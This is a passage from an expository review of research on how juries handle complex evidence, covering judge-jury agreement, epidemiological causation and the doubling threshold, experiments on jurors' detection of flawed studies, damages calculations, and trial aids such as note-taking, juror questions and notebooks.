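The complexity results are weaker evidence than an experiment would normally provide. The researchers randomized whether jurors could take notes and ask questions, but they could not randomize complexity, so complex trials may have differed from simple ones in many other ways. The number of trials was also small. If the 67 civil trials were split into an easier half and a harder half, the agreement rates would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Including the criminal trials makes the test more sensitive, but the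 study could still have missed a moderate effect of complexity.

### What agreement with a judge shows

Kalven and Zeisel's study of over 4,000 trials in the 1950s found that judges and juries agreed in 78% of civil cases. Vidmar adds that the disagreements did not favor either side, that juries' awards were about 20% higher than the judges' would have been, and that judges usually considered the jury's verdict reasonable even when they disagreed with it. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues later repeated part of the study with criminal trials. Hans reports that Kalven and Zeisel had found similar rates of disagreement in easy and difficult cases, and that disagreement was not strongly linked to complexity in the later study either. Judges in the later study were more likely than juries to favor conviction. The strength of the evidence was the factor most closely related to the verdict, whether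 judges or jurors rated it.

Plaintiffs win about half of American civil jury trials, so a judge and a jury each deciding by coin toss would agree about 50% of the time. Heuer and Penrod's 63% agreement rate is slightly closer to chance than to Kalven and Zeisel's 78%. It also comes from few trials and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Even high agreement does not show that either party understood the evidence. Suppose that every trial has one correct verdict, which is itself doubtful, and that judge and jury agree in 78 of 100 trials. The jury's accuracy could still be almost anything within a wide range:

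| Assumption | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Jury's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The jury is always right | 78 | 0 | 22 | 100% |
| Both are equally accurate, and their errors are unrelated | 76 | 2 | 22 | 87% |
| The judge is always right | 78 | 0 | 22 | 78% |
| The same misleading testimony often fools both | 58 | 20 | 22 | 69% |

Judges can misunderstand scientific evidence too, so a jury that agrees with the judge may still be wrong. Hans cites a study in which only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology in college. In *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, a judge who heard two weeks of conflicting expert testimony without a jury admitted that he had paid close attention to the experts' demeanor, tone and possible motives. Samuel Gross, whose analysis Vidmar reports, thought the judge's opinion was carefully reasoned but scientifically wrong,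 because the judge had relied on witnesses who misread the research. If a jury had found for the same side for the same reasons, a study of judge-jury agreement would have counted the two as agreeing.

Doctors' ratings are a better benchmark than judges' opinions for medical evidence. Mark Taragin and colleagues obtained insurers' files on 8,231 malpractice cases in New Jersey, in which physicians had privately rated whether the care was negligent. Plaintiffs won 24% of the 988 cases that juries decided. Physicians had tended to rate the care as negligent or ambiguous in cases plaintiffs won, and as favorable or ambiguous in cases they lost. This is good evidence that malpractice verdicts follow the medical facts to some extent, but the match may be weaker than it looks because an ambiguous rating fits either verdict.

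### Lempert's thirteen trials

Lempert studied 13 individual trials (Vidmar counts 12) that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had examined in some depth. They included antitrust cases, an asbestos case, and disputes over polluted groundwater and trade secrets. According to Hans, Lempert rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and the other two as low on defensibility.

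He blamed the two poor verdicts mostly on people other than the jurors. In the asbestos trial, the plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease, of varying severity. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defense called no one to explain that its course varies. The jury set each award assuming that every plaintiff would become as ill as the lead plaintiff, who was very ill. In the groundwater case, the jury asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and received a confusing answer. The jurors guessed wrong and gave inconsistent answers, and the courts overturned the verdict.

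Lempert's diagnosis of the asbestos case is fair, since the jurors drew a reasonable conclusion from what they had heard. But they also let the worst injury raise the awards to everyone else, as one would expect from Horowitz and Bordens's experiments. The defense might have lost the same way even if it had called the missing witness. The court is easier to blame in the verdict-form case. Heuer and Penrod found that special verdict forms, which list specific questions for the jury to answer, helped jurors more than several other aids, so a badly written one can presumably do real harm.

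A defensible verdict doesn't show that jurors understood the evidence well. In two of the cases, Lempert himself thought that only a specialist could have adequately understood the expert evidence. But he was wary of stories about confused jurors, because journalists often collect them weeks after the trial, when memories have faded, and because a confused juror may assume that everyone else was confused too. The law professor Arthur Austin also found confusion when he interviewed two juries that heard the same antitrust case, the first of which had deadlocked. He concluded that they grasped the basic facts but little of the economics.

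### Why laboratory and field results seem to conflict

The mock trials show that complexity makes jurors worse at their task, while the field studies show that it does not make them disagree with judges more often. These findings are compatible, partly because the studies measure different things. Horowitz and his colleagues tested memory, reasoning and the ability to give each of four plaintiffs an appropriate award. Heuer and Penrod's measure of agreement did not separate liability from damages, so a jury that picked the same winner as the judge but divided the money badly could still have counted as agreeing. Disagreement also won't rise if hard cases mislead judges as often as juries, and in the same direction.

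Cases that courts call complex may depend on simple questions. Vidmar describes a malpractice trial in which the jury heard more than a week of testimony about sacral nerves and bladder tests, but the central issue was whether the doctors had told the patient about the risks of the operation. The medical files suggested that they had. In mock trials, by contrast, researchers usually make the difficult evidence matter to the verdict, because otherwise they could not measure its effect.

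In a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, lawyers said they cut and simplified evidence for juries but not for judges. Experiments that add plaintiffs but hold the rest of the trial constant leave out this simplification. Jurors can also adapt to a heavier load when they have time. In the recorded Arizona deliberations, juries talked longer before their first vote when the trial had been longer.

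A national sample of trials also provides little evidence about cases with many plaintiffs, because they are rare. In 1992 mass toxic torts made up about 2% of civil jury trials in large American counties. Data on asbestos trials are more useful and agree with the laboratory findings. White's *Explaining the Flood of Asbestos Litigation* estimated that combining up to seven lawsuits raised plaintiffs' expected return from trial by one-third to one-half. Courts do not combine lawsuits at random, so some of this gain may come from the kind of case or court rather than the combining itself.

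White also found that dividing asbestos trials into stages, or trying a few plaintiffs chosen from a large group, nearly tripled the expected return. This seems to conflict with the 1990 mock trial, in which plaintiffs won less often when the issues were tried separately. One possible reason is that real parties can settle between stages, whereas mock juries always decide.

Defendants' advocates make stronger claims. The Daily BS's *Multiple plaintiffs breed jackpot verdicts, study shows* (2026) reports a study by Christopher Appel, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which often represents corporate defendants. Appel found that juries sometimes award equal sums to plaintiffs with very different health conditions, and he concluded that courts should rarely combine claims. His firm's clients are a reason to treat that conclusion with some caution, but the equal awards are consistent with the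 experiments and with Lempert's asbestos case.

Combining cases may still be worthwhile if courts try a sample of them and apply the average award to the rest, a procedure Saks and Blanck (1992) defend in *Justice Improved*. Juries can value the same injury very differently, so an average over many juries is a steadier measure of its worth than one jury's award. But a single average would overpay people with mild asbestosis and underpay those who are dying, much as juries did with joined plaintiffs in the mock trials. Courts could avoid this by taking a separate sample for each degree of illness.

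## Epidemiology and economic damages

Before a jury can award money for an illness, it has to decide whether the defendant's product caused the illness. Lawyers divide this into general causation, which is whether the product can cause the disease in anyone, and specific causation, which is whether it caused the disease in this plaintiff. In the Roundup trials, the general question was whether the weed killer can cause non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Edwin Hardeman had sprayed Roundup on his property for more than twenty years, and the specific question in his case was whether he would have developed lymphoma without it.

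Specific causation is easy to establish for asbestosis, because only asbestos causes it. But people who were never exposed to Roundup also get lymphoma, and nothing about a tumor shows what caused it. Jurors therefore have to infer the cause of one person's illness from evidence about groups of people. Hans notes that the Roundup experts discussed experiments on rodents, epidemiological studies comparing people with and without lymphoma, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

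In 2019 a federal jury found that Roundup had more likely than not caused Hardeman's lymphoma and awarded him about $80 million, which the judge cut to about $25 million. The judge wrote that the "metaphorical jury is still out" on whether glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes the disease. The two conclusions are compatible because a jury has to choose the likelier answer from the evidence it has heard, while scientists can wait for more data.

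### Relative risk and the doubling threshold

The relative risk (RR) of a disease is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people who never used a weed killer develop lymphoma, compared with 15 of 1,000 otherwise similar people who did. The RR is 1.5. About 10 of the 15 users who developed lymphoma would have done so anyway, so the weed killer accounts for the other 5, or a third of the cases among users.

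The same calculation works for any relative risk. If the risk without exposure is *r*, the risk with exposure is RR × *r*, and the exposure adds the difference:

share of exposed cases due to exposure = (RR × *r* − *r*) ÷ (RR × *r*) = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Cases among 1,000 unexposed people | Cases among 1,000 exposed people | Extra cases | Share due to exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
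| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

If nothing distinguishes a plaintiff from the other exposed people who became ill, the probability that the product caused her illness is the share in the last column. That probability exceeds 50%, as the civil standard requires, only when the relative risk is above 2. In 1995, a federal appeals court adopted this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects, and required the plaintiffs to show that the drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court also gave weight to a doubling of the risk in 1997, but declined to make it a litmus test.

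The threshold makes most sense when a plaintiff has no evidence except epidemiology, and even then the formula can give the wrong answer. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that it counts only extra cases and misses cases that the exposure brought forward. Suppose ten people would have developed lymphoma at 75, but the weed killer causes them to develop it at 65. A study that counts cases up to age 80 will find ten in each group and a relative risk of 1, even though the weed killer made all ten people ill a decade earlier.

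A plaintiff may also differ from the average person in the study. Suppose the relative risk is 1.9, so that 1,000 exposed people have 19 cases, of which 9 are due to the weed killer. The probability that the weed killer caused a given case is then 47%, just short of the threshold. If hepatitis C causes 4 of the 10 background cases, people without hepatitis C have only about 6 background cases for every 9 extra ones, and the probability for a plaintiff in that group rises to 60%. For a plaintiff with hepatitis C, the probability falls. Hardeman had been infected with hepatitis C, and Monsanto's lawyers argued that this could explain his lymphoma.

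The relative risk is an estimate. In 2001 Helen McDuffie and colleagues reported that Canadian men who used glyphosate more than two days a year had about 2.1 times the odds of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, which is close to the relative risk because the disease is rare. Taken at face value, this figure implies that glyphosate caused about 53% of the cases among these men. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 3.7, which corresponds to shares from 17% to 73%. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 50,000 American pesticide applicators, found no overall association in 2018. A juror who applied the threshold to one expert's figure of 2.1 would get a clear answer that the research as a whole does not support.

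The threshold also produces odd results across many lawsuits. In the table, a company whose product has a relative risk of 1.5 would pay for none of the 5 extra cases, while one whose product has a relative risk of 3 would pay for all 30 cases, though it caused only 20. Damages would match the harm better if each plaintiff received a share, such as a third when the relative risk is 1.5, but courts usually award full damages or nothing.

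Mock jurors' resistance to naked statistics suggests that they would hesitate to find a company liable on a relative risk alone, even a high one. Plaintiffs usually also call a doctor who testifies to having ruled out other causes, which gives jurors evidence specific to the plaintiff.

### The Bendectin trials

Bendectin was a morning sickness drug that its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling in 1983 as lawsuits accumulated. In *Daubert*, the company's expert cited more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal experiments, test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and their own reanalysis of the epidemiology. Juries in several Bendectin cases found for the plaintiffs, but judges overturned nearly all of these verdicts.

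The law professor Joseph Sanders, who compared the scientific literature with the testimony, blamed much of this on how trials present science. Each side calls its own experts, so jurors may see two evenly matched groups of scientists even when the published research overwhelmingly supports one side. Weak evidence can take up as much court time as strong evidence.

Under Sanders's explanation, jurors are still partly responsible, because the company's experts did describe the epidemiology. Jurors who understood why a study of thousands of women is better evidence about human birth defects than a test on animal cells could have given it more weight, regardless of the number of witnesses. But that requires some knowledge of research methods. Hans cites a National Science Foundation report in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group and 50% could recognize a scientific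 hypothesis. On a jury of twelve drawn at random, about seven people would know why researchers need the 1,000 people who never used the weed killer.

### Whether jurors notice flawed research

Since *Daubert*, federal judges have had to check whether expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. If a judge misses a flaw, jurors have to catch it. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera and her colleagues varied the quality of a study that an expert described in court and tested whether jurors noticed.

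In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) presented undergraduate mock jurors with a study in a hostile work environment lawsuit. They varied the study's construct validity, meaning how well it measured what it claimed to measure, and gave some jurors cues such as whether a journal had published it. The jurors did not respond to the difference in construct validity. They rated the study's quality more favorably when it had been published, but publication did not change their verdicts. Construct validity is also a problem in the Roundup research, because farmers' reports of how often they sprayed decades ago reflect their memories as well as their exposure.

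McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 adults eligible for jury duty a similar case. The plaintiff's expert had studied how sexualized advertisements affected men's behavior toward a woman who interviewed them afterwards. One version of the study was sound. A second had no control group, because every man saw the sexualized advertisements. A third had a confound, because one woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualized advertisements and another interviewed the rest. In the fourth, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the results. Participants rated the study and its expert lower when the control group was missing than when the study was sound, but the other two flaws made no significant difference to these ratings, and none of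 the flaws affected verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, repeated the test with 223 adults and a criminal case. A ten-year-old girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and a defense expert testified about his experiment on how suggestive questions affect children's memories of a medical exam. Participants rated the quality of his evidence from 1 to 7:

| Version of the expert's study | Participants who noticed the feature | Average quality rating |
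| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | not applicable | 4.85 |
| No control group: every child heard suggestive questions | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound: suggestive questions covered only minor details, neutral ones only central details | 86% | 4.28 |
| Experimenter bias: the interviewer knew the expected results | 90% | 4.32 |

Participants evidently read the testimony carefully. Nearly all of those who read about the biased interviewer could report that she had known the expected results, but most did not seem to appreciate why this mattered. Warnings to pay closer attention would therefore probably not help much.

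Only the drop in ratings for the missing control group was statistically significant, and McAuliff and Duckworth conclude that jurors are insensitive to the other flaws. But the averages suggest that jurors may respond weakly to those flaws. Ratings for the confounded and biased studies fell about half as far as ratings for the study without a control group, and with only about 56 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of that size.

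Unexpectedly, when the study lacked a control group, participants were surer of the defendant's guilt if the study was published in a journal (6.1 out of 7) than if it was unpublished (4.8), even though the defense had offered it. McAuliff and Duckworth think this effect is probably not robust, because it appeared on only one measure.

The study's quality did not change verdicts in this experiment either, but there was little reason for it to, because the case turned mainly on whether to believe the girl or her stepfather, and the expert had shown only that suggestive questions can distort children's memories. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, a recent experiment with short case summaries, also reports that signs of good or bad methods did not affect judgments of guilt, but the summaries included no competing evidence for participants to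 weigh against the research. Flaws in the epidemiology would matter more in a Roundup trial, where the verdict may depend on that evidence.

These experiments all used psychological studies, so applying their results to epidemiology takes some guesswork. The flaws in those studies do have counterparts in research on Roundup. Farmers who spray Roundup often use other pesticides, which can confound a comparison with people who use neither, and a pathologist who knows which rodents received the chemical may see more tumors in them. Jurors in the Roundup trials had lawyers to point out such problems, while the written summaries gave participants in the experiments much less of this help.

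Judges and lawyers do not seem to notice these flaws more often than jurors. McAuliff and Duckworth describe an earlier experiment in which judges decided whether to admit the sexual harassment expert. They admitted the expert 17% of the time when the study was sound, 11% when it lacked a control group, 17% when it was confounded and 24% when it was biased. Most judges rejected each version, which makes differences hard to detect, but the sound study had no apparent advantage. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that 95% of attorneys in a related experiment said they would try to exclude the testimony, whatever the study's quality.

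### When experts disagree

The Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence would protect jurors from bad science that a judge admitted. Kovera's research supports this only in part. In one experiment, cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped mock jurors notice a missing control group. In others, it did not help them notice poor construct validity or an unreliable psychological test.

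Lora Levett and Kovera tested opposing experts in 2008 with another child abuse case. A defense expert described either a sound or a flawed study of children's suggestibility. Some participants heard no other expert, some heard a prosecution expert give ordinary opposing testimony, and some heard a prosecution expert criticize the methods of the defense study. Participants who heard an opposing expert were more likely to convict, whether or not the defense study was sound and whether or not the opponent had discussed its methods. The opposing expert made them more skeptical of experts in general instead of helping them tell good research from bad.

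Accounts of this experiment differ slightly. Hans writes that participants recognized that one study was better than the other. McAuliff and Duckworth report that quality ratings differed only when the opposing expert criticized the methods, and even then the difference was only marginally significant. In both accounts, the opposing expert did as much damage to good research as to bad.

The presence of a critic is weak evidence that a study is flawed, even for a juror who cannot tell which expert is right. Suppose a lawyer with a decent budget can find a critic for 95% of sound studies and for every flawed one. Hearing a critic then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, in favor of a flaw, which should hardly change a juror's mind. In the Bendectin trials, one side found experts even though 30 studies supported the other. What a critic says may be much more informative than the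 critic's presence.

Kovera reports that an opposing expert did help jurors when he used a visual demonstration to explain the other expert's errors and why they undermined that expert's conclusions. Perhaps the demonstration let jurors follow the argument, so they didn't have to judge it by who made it.

Opposing experts seem to have had more effect in other experiments. Hans describes one by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which a defense expert neutralized fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about methods and error rates was less effective. In a later experiment on firearms, however, a defense expert reduced the impact of the prosecution's examiner by describing research on the limits of such comparisons. These results show that a second expert can weaken the first one's testimony, but they do not show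 whether the second expert weakens strong evidence less than weak evidence. The Levett and Kovera experiment is a reason to doubt that opposing experts have this selective effect.

A court could give jurors a better reason to trust an expert by having that expert review the case blind, without knowing which side is paying. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* describes an online experiment in which 275 mock jurors watched a malpractice trial with two medical experts. Making one expert blind doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that expert testified for and changed awards by more than $100,000. Without a blind expert, 46% of participants found negligence. Doubling the odds for the plaintiff would raise that to about 63%, and doubling them for the defense would lower it to about 30%.

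In the staged trial, the doctor had been negligent, so a blind expert for the defense moved participants away from the right answer. Trusting blind experts is still sensible if they are right more often than other experts, and they probably are, because they have no client to please. But jurors can use this shortcut without understanding the medicine any better.

Jurors also judge research partly by whether they like its conclusion. Hans describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one showing that it deters crime and one showing that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and the mixed evidence pushed the groups further apart. Law students and state judges showed a similar preference in a later experiment. Scientific literacy may not prevent this bias, because in climate change research the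 more scientifically literate participants were more biased. A juror who distrusts chemical companies may therefore look harder for flaws in the Roundup studies that Monsanto funded. Since the funding is a legitimate reason for scrutiny, her bias would be hard to distinguish from good judgment.

### Lost earnings and present value

Once jurors find a defendant liable, they may have to calculate what the plaintiff would have earned. The award is usually paid as a lump sum, which the plaintiff can invest, so replacing $50,000 due in a year takes less than $50,000 today. The present value of a future payment is the amount that, if invested today, would grow to equal it by the time it is due. At 4% interest, the present value of $50,000 due in one year is $50,000 ÷ 1.04, or about $48,077.

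Suppose lymphoma forces a worker to retire three years early from a job that pays $50,000 at the end of each year:

| Payment due in | Calculation | Present value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $50,000 ÷ 1.04 | $48,077 |
| 2 years | $50,000 ÷ 1.04² | $46,228 |
| 3 years | $50,000 ÷ 1.04³ | $44,450 |
| Total | | $138,755 |

If she invests $138,755 at 4%, she can withdraw $50,000 a year and will have nothing left after the third withdrawal. Jurors who multiplied $50,000 by three would award $150,000, about 8% too much.

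The interest rate matters much more over a whole career. A worker who loses $50,000 a year for 30 years loses $1.5 million in total. The present value of those earnings is $1.12 million at 2% interest, $865,000 at 4% and $688,000 at 6%. Two economists who agree about the worker's job, salary and retirement date can therefore reach estimates more than $430,000 apart because they use different interest rates. Raises of 3% a year would increase the present value at 4% interest from $865,000 to about $1.26 million.

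Jurors are unlikely to have their own opinion about the right interest rate, so they depend on the economists. The best evidence on how jurors respond when economic experts disagree comes from a case about the price of crushed rock.

### A statistical model against a yardstick

Diamond and Casper showed a 75-minute videotaped trial to 1,022 people who had reported for jury duty in Cook County, Illinois. In the case, two suppliers that controlled 70% of Colorado's crushed rock business had agreed to fix prices, and a road builder sued them. An earlier trial had established the price-fixing, so the jurors only had to decide how much it had cost him. His expert estimated the loss at $490,000 and conceded it might be as little as $420,000. The defense expert estimated it at $35,000 and conceded it might be as much as $105,000.

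One expert used a statistical model of past prices to predict what rock would have cost without the price-fixing agreement. The other used a "yardstick", the prices paid by a similar road builder in a state without price-fixing. Diamond and Casper swapped the experts' sides in half of the trials. Averaged over all versions, individual jurors awarded $216,515 when the statistical expert testified for the plaintiff and $200,813 when the yardstick expert did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

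The statistical expert's lower ratings for clarity (3.7 out of 7, against 4.9) and higher ratings for expertise (5.3 against 4.8) seem to have offset each other. Jurors who found the two experts about equally clear awarded the plaintiff $220,517 with the statistical expert and $168,223 with the yardstick expert. This suggests that a statistician who explains himself clearly has an advantage, but these jurors were not a random group. They may, for instance, have had more training in mathematics and so been more willing to trust a model.

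Diamond and Casper also tested whether jurors find numerical testimony more persuasive when they understand it less. Jurors who understood an expert poorly found him slightly less persuasive, and this held for both experts. The correlations were only 0.12 and 0.09, so comprehension explained about 1% of the variation in how persuasive jurors found each expert.

Every version had an expert on each side, so the experiment could not test what a second expert adds. The plaintiff's expert, who testified first, had an advantage. Jurors rated each actor as clearer, more expert, more persuasive and more trustworthy when that actor testified for the plaintiff rather than the defense.

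The jurors' awards clustered at the amounts the lawyers and witnesses had stressed, such as $35,000 and $490,000. About 70% of awards fell within the range one of the experts had claimed. Many jurors seem to have chosen an expert instead of calculating their own answer, which may be all a layperson can do when two models' estimates differ by a factor of 14.

### Telling jurors that the judge will triple the award

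In an American antitrust case, the judge automatically triples the jury's award to punish the defendant and deter others. Courts usually keep this from jurors, because they might reduce their awards to avoid giving the plaintiff a windfall. Diamond and Casper varied what the judge said about it:

| What the judge told jurors | Average individual award | Amount after tripling |
| --- | --- | --- |
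| Nothing about tripling | $211,960 | $635,880 |
| The court will triple the award | $155,281 | $465,843 |
| The court will triple it, but this should not affect the award | $176,067 | $528,201 |
| The same warning, with the reason for tripling | $213,722 | $641,166 |

Juries that heard the bare warning mentioned tripling 4.5 times on average during deliberations, compared with about 20 times for those that heard no warning. But the bare warning did not significantly raise awards. When the judge explained that Congress tripled awards to punish and deter price-fixing, jurors awarded about as much as those who did not know about tripling, apparently because they followed an instruction that made sense to them.

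In another version, the judge tried to keep jurors focused on compensation by telling them that he would add an amount for punishment if necessary. Their average award was instead the highest of any group, at $259,172. Diamond and Casper think that mentioning punishment made the case seem more serious, while leaving jurors unsure that the judge would impose it.

About 400 of the participants also deliberated, mostly in groups of six. The juries' awards averaged $269,444, 26% more than their members' average before deliberating. Group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already favor, cannot explain the increase, because three quarters of the juries that started with a clear leaning favored the defense. Polarization should therefore have lowered awards.

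Of the 60 juries whose deliberations Diamond and Casper transcribed, only seven calculated an average of their members' figures, and only four adopted it. The best predictor of a jury's award was the median of its members' initial awards. Forepersons had more influence than other jurors only if they said they had taken a statistics course. Choosing such a foreperson seems sensible, but whether it improved the result is unknown because the experiment had no correct award for comparison.

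### Turning severity into a figure

Unlike lost profits and lost earnings, pain and suffering have no method of calculation. Edith Greene and Brian Bornstein, in *Precious Little Guidance*, argue that jury instructions on damages are vague because the law is deliberately vague, so that juries can fit awards to very different circumstances. They think this vagueness explains why some awards look illogical.

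Hans and the psychologist Valerie Reyna have proposed that jurors choose an award in three steps rather than by calculating it. A juror first decides whether the plaintiff deserves money, then forms a rough idea, or gist, of whether the amount should be small, medium or large, and only then looks for a number that seems to fit. Two jurors can agree that an injury is severe and deserves "a lot", but one may write $500,000 and the other $5 million. On this account, much of the variation between awards comes from the last step and is weak evidence of how well jurors understood the injury.

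Reyna, Hans and colleagues tested the gist account in 2015 by showing mock jurors different dollar amounts for comparison. Even amounts unrelated to the case influenced awards, but amounts that conveyed whether a sum was small or large had the most consistent effects. Jurors' sense of how severe the damage was predicted their awards. Their skill with numbers did not predict the size of awards, but it was associated with less variation between them once the researchers controlled for gist.

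The account could also explain why so many awards in the price-fixing trial matched the experts' figures. A juror who thought the road builder had lost a great deal could choose $490,000 without understanding the model behind it. Lawyers who ask for a specific sum for pain and suffering also give jurors a number to use, and an economist's estimate of lost earnings may unintentionally do the same by giving them a large number to compare with the pain.

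## Note-taking, questions to witnesses and teaching aids

Courts traditionally expected jurors to sit silently, take no notes and learn the law at the end of the trial, even when the expert testimony was long or conflicting. In the mid-1990s, several American states and many individual judges began to let jurors take notes, put written questions to witnesses, or keep a notebook of key documents and definitions.

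Researchers have evaluated these aids in two ways, which often give different answers. They can ask jurors whether an aid helped, which mostly measures satisfaction, or they can ask questions with known answers, which measures comprehension. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, review pilot programs in which courts tried the aids in real trials and surveyed the jurors afterwards. Large majorities approved:

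| Aid | Program | What jurors said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | Massachusetts | 96% found them at least somewhat helpful |
| Notes | Tennessee | 80% found them helpful in deliberation |
| Questions | Los Angeles | 92% had very positive opinions of the procedure |
| Questions | Ohio | 63% said the answers helped them decide |
| Notebooks | Ohio | 72% found them helpful |
| Notebooks | Tennessee | 90% found them useful |

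Jurors' approval is a good reason to allow an aid that is cheap and harmless, but jurors who like being able to take notes can still misunderstand DNA evidence.

### Notes

Notes should help jurors remember testimony, keep them attentive and make them more confident in their verdict. Opponents feared that jurors would miss testimony while writing, trust a mistake in their notes over a correct memory, or defer to whoever had taken the most notes.

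Before their national experiment, Heuer and Penrod tested these claims in a Wisconsin field experiment published in 1988. Jurors in half of the 67 trials could take notes, and about two thirds of them did. According to Dann and colleagues' summary, the notes did not improve jurors' recall or their application of the judge's instructions, get them to say more in deliberation, or make them more confident in the verdict. Satisfaction with the trial rose only marginally. Heuer and Penrod also found none of the feared harms. The notes were accurate and favored neither side, writing did not distract jurors, and note-takers had no unfair advantage in deliberations, which took no longer than usual.

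In the national experiment, 87% of the jurors who were allowed to take notes did so. Heuer and Penrod again found no significant difference in recall or satisfaction, and none of the harms.

Their evidence about memory is weak because they relied on jurors' own reports. A juror who has forgotten a fact usually doesn't know it, so she cannot report that notes would have helped her remember it. The reassuring results about distraction have the same weakness, since a juror may not know that she missed a sentence while writing.

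David Rosenhan and colleagues tested recall in a mock trial with 128 college students and found that those who took notes remembered more and felt more involved. The most common recall score was 39 among note-takers and 10 among the others, but the most common score is a poor summary of a group. The researchers called the effect statistically significant but "not robust".

ForsterLee and Horowitz found broader benefits when they gave adults eligible for jury duty a complex injury lawsuit. Juries that took notes organized the evidence better and stayed closer to it in their deliberations. They were also better at recognizing facts from the trial and rejecting plausible statements that no witness had made. This matters because jurors who build a story out of the testimony may fill its gaps with things they never heard. These results fit the experiment by Horowitz and Bordens in which six-person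 juries without notes awarded the most money to multiple plaintiffs. Together, the laboratory studies are decent evidence that notes help when a case has many facts to keep apart, and they outweigh jurors' own reports that notes made no difference.

### Questions to witnesses

A juror who misunderstands an expert's first answer may misunderstand everything that follows. Letting jurors ask questions should correct such misunderstandings and show the lawyers what they have failed to explain. In the usual procedure, jurors write down their questions after the lawyers have finished with a witness. The judge discusses each question with the lawyers and decides whether to ask it. Critics worried that jurors would start to argue for one side, resent having a question refused, or drag out the trial.

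Heuer and Penrod tested juror questions in Wisconsin too. Jurors who were allowed to ask them were more confident that they had enough information to decide the case, and the lawyers got some useful feedback. But the researchers found too little evidence that questions brought out important facts or made jurors more satisfied with the trial overall. Questions did not noticeably prolong trials, surprise the lawyers or burden the judge, and jurors did not ask inappropriate ones.

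In the national experiment, jurors asked at least one question in 51 of the 71 trials where the judge invited questions. They said the answers clarified the evidence and helped them get at the truth, and they felt somewhat better informed. Heuer and Penrod found little evidence that the questions alerted the court or the lawyers to particular issues. They also found that lawyers felt free to object, that jurors did not become advocates or give too much weight to the answers to their own questions, and that the procedure did not make trials less fair.

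Defense lawyers worried more specifically that jurors' questions would help prosecutors fill holes in a weak case. After Colorado courts allowed questions in 239 criminal trials, only 16% of judges and 23% of lawyers thought the questions had helped the prosecution meet its burden of proof. Still, 90% of prosecutors favored the procedure, compared with 30% of defense lawyers. These are opinions, and the gap between prosecutors and defense lawyers suggests that both expect questions to help the prosecution more.

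The questions themselves are better evidence of how jurors think. The Arizona project that recorded civil deliberations also collected 257 questions that jurors asked experts in 50 trials. Only 5.8%, about 15 questions, concerned the expert's credentials. Jurors were evidently engaging with what the experts had told them, but this doesn't contradict the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, in which credentials swayed mock jurors when testimony was complex. Lawyers usually present an expert's qualifications first, so jurors have little left to ask about them, and a juror who trusts an expert because of those qualifications has no reason to ask anything. Jurors asked experts about five questions per trial, so most jurors may have asked none.

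Nicole Mott analyzed 2,271 juror questions from 164 civil and criminal trials. Jurors mainly wanted to clarify earlier testimony or learn what professionals in the field commonly do. The median was 7 questions per trial but the mean was about 14, so a few trials must have produced many more questions than the rest.

### The mitochondrial DNA experiment

The Delaware mock trial on mitochondrial DNA tested whether jurors who could ask questions understood the evidence better, which none of these field studies did. Michael Dann, a retired Arizona judge, ran it in 2003 with Hans and Kaye, assisted by Erin Farley and Stephanie Albertson. The 480 mock jurors closely resembled the county's jury pool in age, sex and race.

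The researchers adapted the videotaped trial from a Connecticut bank robbery case, *State v. Pappas*, in which mitochondrial DNA from hairs in the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA is weaker evidence of identity than the DNA in the cell nucleus, because everyone in the same maternal line shares it.

The two experts counted six and about 57 possible sources because they defined a match differently. The FBI's expert testified that 1 white man in 5,072 has the matching type, which gave him his 99.98% exclusion figure. The defense expert objected that one person can carry two versions of this DNA that differ at a single point (heteroplasmy). For this reason, the FBI does not exclude a man whose DNA differs from the sample at only one point. Nine men in its database differed from the hairs in this way, and counting them raised the figure to 10 in 5,072, or 0.2%.

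Participants watched the trial in one of six versions, with ten juries of eight in each:

- no aids
- notes only
- notes and questions to the experts
- notes and a checklist of points to settle before accepting an expert's conclusion
- notes and a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses
- all four aids

Jurors who could ask questions wrote them down during a break after each expert. Dann screened them, and a DNA specialist answered by telephone.

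Jurors said that taking notes, asking questions, and using checklists and notebooks all improved their understanding and recall, but only checklists and notebooks improved their comprehension test scores. The case for notebooks is stronger, because Dann and colleagues claim a measured gain only for notebooks when they summarize their results.

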